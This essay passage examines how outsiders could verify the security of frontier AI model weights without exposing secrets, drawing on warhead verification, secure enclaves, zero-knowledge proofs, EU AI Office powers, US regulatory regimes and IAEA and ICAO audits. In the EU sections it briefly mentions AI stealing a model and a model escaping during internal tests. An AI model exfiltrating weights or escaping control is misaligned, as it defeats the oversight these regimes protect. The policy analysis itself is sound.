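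The owner worries that the device will leak the design, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to show green every time. Random selection can help. The owner supplies ten devices, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the inspectors can recognise tampering, they have a 90% chance of finding a single rigged device, and they are certain to find at least one if the owner has rigged two or more. The owner can then check the remaining device for hidden transmitters before it goes near a warhead, but the inspectors must watch to make sure nobody alters it.

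A lump of plutonium of the right size would also turn the light green. A stricter test compares each object with a reference warhead. In 2014 the physicist Alexander Glaser and two colleagues proposed a way to do this without the detectors ever recording the secret. The method sends neutrons through the object to a grid of detectors, which the owner has secretly preloaded with counts. The owner preloads 700 counts where the reference warhead would let 300 neutrons through, and 550 where it would let 450 through. If the object matches the reference, every detector ends up at about 1,000, and the inspectors learn only that the two match. A different object would leave a visible pattern. The inspectors choose at random which preloaded detectors to use with which object, so the owner can't prepare a special set for a fake.

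The inspectors still need a reason to believe the reference is a real warhead. They might pick one at random from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to keep fakes on its own missiles. Weight security has no similar source for a reference that inspectors could trust.

### What enclaves and proofs can confirm

A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a computer chip that hides its data even from the machine's operator. Many enclaves can report what software they are running. The chip calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. An outsider then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved version. A reviewer could use this to confirm that every listed server with a copy of the weights is running the approved software, without receiving the software or its settings.

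A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical way to show that a secret file meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. A developer might use one to prove to the reviewer, without revealing any names, that at most 20 accounts on its access list can read the weights and that none of them controls two layers of security.

Both methods confirm that a configuration has certain properties, but neither shows that these are enough to stop an attacker. Someone has to decide whether 20 accounts are too many, and whether the approved software has a flaw that an intelligence agency could use. A matching hash is reassuring only if a competent person has examined the approved version, much as a matching warhead is reassuring only if the reference was genuine. A proof about an access list can be valid even if the list is false. Signed reports from 1,000 servers would not reveal a copy of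 the weights on a server that the developer did not mention.

The hardware is also a risk. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, and a chip's manufacturer could in principle build in a weakness. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. They also describe an experiment in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used enclaves on Nvidia chips to run evaluations that protected both sides' secrets. So far the experiment has involved only small systems outside normal use.

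These tools would be most useful after a person has read the design. An assessor could approve the settings that matter most, such as the limit on outbound data and the rules for access to the weights, and give the reviewer their hashes. The servers would then regularly report the hashes of their current settings, and a mismatch would prompt another visit. This would solve much of the problem of files going out of date. The assessor would have to choose the settings carefully, because a hash of everything would change with every routine update, and the reviewer would soon ignore the mismatches.

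### What the EU can demand

Regulators still get most of their detail by asking for it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures.

The Commission sent its first formal requests later that month. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they covered cybersecurity, the protection of physical infrastructure, and how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators. It did not send the questions to some developers because it had already had close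 discussions with them. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the recipients.

Each request must state its purpose, the information required and the deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model. Inadequate safeguards can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers sent network diagrams or a few general paragraphs.

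The Commission has some ways to check what it hears. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Commission can interview a company's staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The article also says the AI Office was adding 38 people, which is few for work that goes far beyond weight security. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

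The security of whoever reads the architecture deserves the same scrutiny, especially after the intrusion at CISA. In May, when a journalist asked how the European Commission would protect any access it gained to advanced models, its spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The timing of the EU's powers is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to copy them. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt the Act covers incidents during internal tests, but a Commission official has argued that it can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. A body that approves training runs would need a clear right to information before training starts.

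The EU also has a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art. Under the code's security commitment, a developer names the attackers it intends to stop, adopts measures to stop them, and describes both to the AI Office. The attackers must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others the developer expects. The listed measures include a secure internal register of every device and location that holds the weights. An assessor would need this register to check for errors of scope.

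The developer still makes many of the important choices. It could perhaps plan only for criminals, arguing that it doesn't expect an attack by a leading intelligence agency. Martino Lena complains that a developer can meet the code's requirements while disclosing little. She proposes that the AI Office publish a standard list of the judgements developers have to make, so that the office can compare them. For weight security, the choice of which attackers to plan for should be near the top of that list.

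### Regimes that set outcomes and still read the plans

American experience suggests that regulators who set outcomes still need to see companies' security plans. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compared seven American security regimes. The rules for chemical plants came closest to judging outcomes. They set 18 objectives, such as deterring theft and securing computer systems, and let each plant decide how to meet them. But plants still had to write vulnerability assessments and security plans for officials to review. Mitch and colleagues explain that flexible standards let companies spend too little, so the overseer has to check whether their measures are good enough.

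The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses performance indicators alongside inspections. Operators report the indicators and any events that could compromise security. The regulator sends more inspectors to operators with repeated or serious problems, but it still inspects those with good indicators.

Security can be poor when no outsider checks it. The Department of Health and Human Services at first relied mainly on healthcare organisations to assess their own protection of patients' data. When it audited a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Department of Defense contractors had also vouched for their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit found that some did not even use multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment.

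Health officials oversaw more than a million organisations and at one point had only 60 investigators, so they could hardly have examined them all. A body that licensed a handful of frontier developers could examine every one. Mitch and colleagues suggest that, for the highest-risk AI developers, the government review a security plan, inspect the developer and carry out its own penetration tests.

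However, they found too little public data to say which regimes produce the best security, so there is no proof that having someone read the security plans prevents more thefts. The people reading the plans can also apply outdated standards. An independent review found that officials had not updated their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

### Confidential findings in nuclear security and aviation

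Two international bodies already send outsiders to examine security and keep most of what they find confidential. One of them, the IAEA, runs an advisory service on the physical protection of nuclear material. A country invites a team of foreign experts, who compare its laws and practices with international guidance and may visit its nuclear sites. The report is confidential unless the country releases it. Canada, for example, has published a version without the sensitive parts.

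Countries are probably more frank with the IAEA team because they choose to take part and nobody punishes them for a bad report. But this voluntary arrangement would also make the visit a poor basis for a licence, because the country agrees the scope with the IAEA, can ignore the recommendations and doesn't have to tell anyone what the team found. A developer might still benefit from such a visit a year before applying for a licence, when it can admit to weaknesses without risking a refusal.

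The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has a stricter system. It audits how well its member countries oversee aviation security, and its auditors both read documents and observe security measures at airports. The audited country receives the full report. Other members can use a secure website to see limited information about how far that country meets the standards. If the auditors find a significant security concern and the country does not resolve it promptly, ICAO tells all the members so that they can protect themselves, for instance by screening flights from that country more thoroughly. ICAO publishes far more about its safety audits, presumably because knowing about a maintenance problem would not help an attacker.

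A licensing body could adopt most of ICAO's system. The developer and its assessor would keep the full findings, and member states would see only a verdict. The body would have to change how it warns members, because governments generally share an interest in preventing attacks on aircraft, but some might use a warning about weak weight security to steal the weights. It should therefore suspend the licence and have the developer secure the weights before it tells members anything, and then tell them only about the suspension.
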